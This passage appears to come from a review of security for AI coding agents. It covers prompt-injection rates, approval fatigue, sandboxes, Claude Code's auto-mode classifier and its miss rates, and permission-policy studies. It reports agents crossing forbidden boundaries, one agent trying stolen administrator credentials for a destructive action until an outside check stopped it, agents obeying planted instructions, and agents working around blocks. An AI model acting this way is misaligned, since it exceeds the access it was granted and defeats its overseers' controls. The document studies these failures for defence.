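Smaller tests from November 2026 also found few successful injections. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code never proposed an unauthorised action in 288 runs of a narrow set of tasks. The test therefore could not show whether the extra protection it was meant to evaluate would have worked.

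*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a trial of four coding agents. None of them followed an instruction planted in a code comment, a README or a server's status message, although one followed an instruction planted elsewhere and said so in its report. The agents also overstepped in ways that did not depend on an attacker, crossing a forbidden boundary in 4 of 60 runs without an enforced limit. In another run, a limit blocked a destructive request seven times from an agent using a DeepSeek model. The agent reported that the limit had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. It behaved much like the agent at PocketOS, but a check outside the model stopped it. The trial was too small to settle its main questions.

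### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Codex's rate of 5.83%, ten attempts would give a 45% chance, and 50 attempts would give 95%. At 0.09%, the attacker would need about 770 attempts for a 50% chance.

An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can spread those attempts across many people. Suppose one plants an instruction in the documentation of a popular library, and 10,000 agents read it. At a rate of 0.09%, about nine of them would follow it.

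If none of 720 independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 40 of the 10,000 agents would be compromised.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Codex's rate corresponds to 42 successes in 720 attempts, and most of those could have come from four scenarios that worked nearly every time. In that case, an attacker who kept repeating one of the other 68 scenarios would almost always fail, but would succeed almost at once after switching to one of the four. A defender can't assume that the attacker will keep using a text that fails.

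### How often users approve

If the model can't be relied on to refuse, the traditional safeguard is to ask the user for approval. According to Anthropic's data, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in an earlier count and 97% by August 2026. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently do push back when a question seems worth their attention.

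Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the testers saw a prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is strong evidence of approval fatigue. However, the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, so developers working on their own systems may be more careful.

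Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the reviewer had allowed. Asking them to check its approvals would therefore have added almost no protection, and 110 dangerous commands would have passed both checks.

Many users also turn the prompts off. About half of Claude Code's terminal users have written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules cover an entire programming language, such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks. A product that prompts too often can therefore leave users less protected than one that rarely prompts.

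### Fewer prompts with a sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing, which lets many commands run without approval, cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of the remaining requests are for internet access.

Both figures come from vendors and measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is twice as good. Haugland also doesn't say whether the two groups of Cursor agents were doing similar work. Users may have turned the sandbox off for the tasks that needed the most permissions, which would exaggerate its benefit. Still, both companies found that restricting the agent let it work more independently, because users had less reason to supervise each step.

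### A classifier in place of the user

Some actions have to run outside the sandbox, and some users don't have one. Claude Code's auto mode sends these unsandboxed actions to a classifier, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Claude Code first applies fixed rules, which let the agent read files, search, and make ordinary edits in the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands that no narrow rule allows, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

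The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it chooses to block, it reasons at length about the same information before making a final decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user instead.

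Anthropic measured both steps on three sets of actions:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, from 52 real cases where the agent went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step makes the classifier practical to use. In a task with 200 tool calls, the quick check alone would block about 17 harmless actions, while the full process would block about one. But the full process also misses more dangerous actions. Its 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

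In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It says auto mode should not replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

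Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of this gain came on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvements generalised beyond known examples.

Among real user sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because a language model graded the sessions and users had chosen their own modes, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

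### Enforced policies on office tasks

A classifier evaluates each action as it arises. CaMeL (described in the previous section) and Progent, another research system, instead enforce a policy with ordinary software. Progent has a model write a list of permitted tools and inputs for each task, and updates the list as results arrive.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared them with three other defences on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, messages, travel and office work. For each task, the researchers generated actions that the task didn't need, such as paying a different account, and checked whether each defence would allow them, giving more weight to more harmful actions. They also measured how many of the benchmark's own injection attacks each defence would have allowed, and how many tasks the agent could still complete when there was no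 attack.

| Defence | Unneeded privilege left open | Attacks allowed | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% and 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant, which predicts the user's decision | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% and 74.2% |
| AC4A, which sets permissions once per task | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% and 50.5% |
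| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% and 89.0% |

The figures in this table describe what the defence would do if the model had already followed the injected instruction. An allowed attack would not necessarily succeed, because the model might not follow that instruction.

CaMeL allowed the fewest attacks but lowered the agent's task completion rate by 22 percentage points. Progent allowed about twice as many attacks and did not lower the completion rate. These effects depend partly on the model. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the drop was 4 points for CaMeL and 5 for Progent. In CaMeL's case, the smaller model also did the tasks, and it completed fewer of them even without CaMeL.

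Auto mode left about three times as much privilege open as the research systems. Listing the tools each task needed, without limiting their inputs, left 35.5% open, which is not much worse than auto mode. But auto mode refused at most 2.5% of the legitimate actions it was tested on, while CaMeL refused 32% of the same actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, because Anthropic designed it for coding and expects users to describe which outside services they trust.

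Sharma and colleagues also used the benchmark's answers to build an ideal policy that allowed only the actions each task needed. It left 0.2% of unneeded privilege open and still permitted 91% of the necessary actions. Tight permissions therefore need not block much useful work if someone knows in advance what the task requires. The defences in the table had to predict this, and most of their drawbacks came from wrong predictions.

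### Coding under enforced restrictions

Office tasks are more predictable than programming. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much stricter permissions hinder coding agents. They tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. Each agent worked first with full administrator rights, then as an ordinary user, and finally under a strict policy that allowed network access to only about 200 sites and made most of the file system outside the working folders read-only.

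Under the strict policy, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Completion rates fell by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, the smallest drop, and by 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, the largest. Grok's cost per task, however, rose by 167%. Agents seldom gave up when the system blocked them. They looked for workarounds, such as building a missing tool from its source code, and often ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer.

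Seven tasks were impossible under the policy. On the other 82, the average success rate was 72.5% with administrator rights, 66.9% as an ordinary user and 65.1% under the strict policy. About three-quarters of the drop came from removing administrator rights, which an agent on a developer's machine often doesn't have. For a developer who already works from an ordinary account, adding the file and network limits might lower the success rate by only about two points, although it would make some tasks more expensive.

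Most of the losses also came from the 32 tasks where the benchmark's standard solution no longer worked under the strict policy and the agents had to find a different method. Their success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50 tasks, where the standard solution still worked, the rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. A company could estimate beforehand how much a new policy would hinder agents by running its usual build and test steps under that policy, and then permit the specific downloads or folders those steps need.

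Davidovich and colleagues' study may overstate the cost of the restrictions, because the agents had to discover them from error messages. Cursor found that its agents recovered from failures much better when told which restriction had caused them. The study measured only the policy's cost and did not test whether it stopped any attacks.

### Do autonomy and least privilege conflict?

The results suggest that strict permissions conflict with completing tasks whose needs are hard to predict. CaMeL completes fewer tasks because it refuses some legitimate actions, and the strict coding policy hurts performance most when the agent has to improvise. CaMeL can also be expensive to run. Davidovich and colleagues cite its developers' finding that it used 2.8 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

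The evidence does not show that every gain in security makes an agent less useful. Progent left slightly less privilege open than AC4A, and its agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks. For the 50 coding tasks with a workable standard solution, strict limits hardly reduced usefulness. The vendors' figures also suggest that a sandbox makes agents more independent, in the sense that they work longer without interrupting the user.

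As models improve, restrictions will probably hinder their work less, because better models are more able to find a permitted way to finish a task. But the same ability can help them get around the restrictions. Anthropic writes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around limits that nobody thought to write down.

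None of these studies measured both security and usefulness for coding agents under an enforced policy. *Ajar* measured both, but for office tasks. *Permission Denied* used coding tasks but no attacks, and Trajectory Labs' published results include attack rates but not how much useful work the agents completed. The studies also don't show how well a classifier works against an attacker who tunes an injection against both the classifier and the current model, or whether developers keep strict settings on after a few weeks of blocked commands. To answer these questions, researchers could ask developers to fix the same set of bugs under default settings, in a sandbox and in a container without real credentials. They would need to adapt the attacks to each setup and record the bugs fixed, the time spent and the attacks that caused harm.
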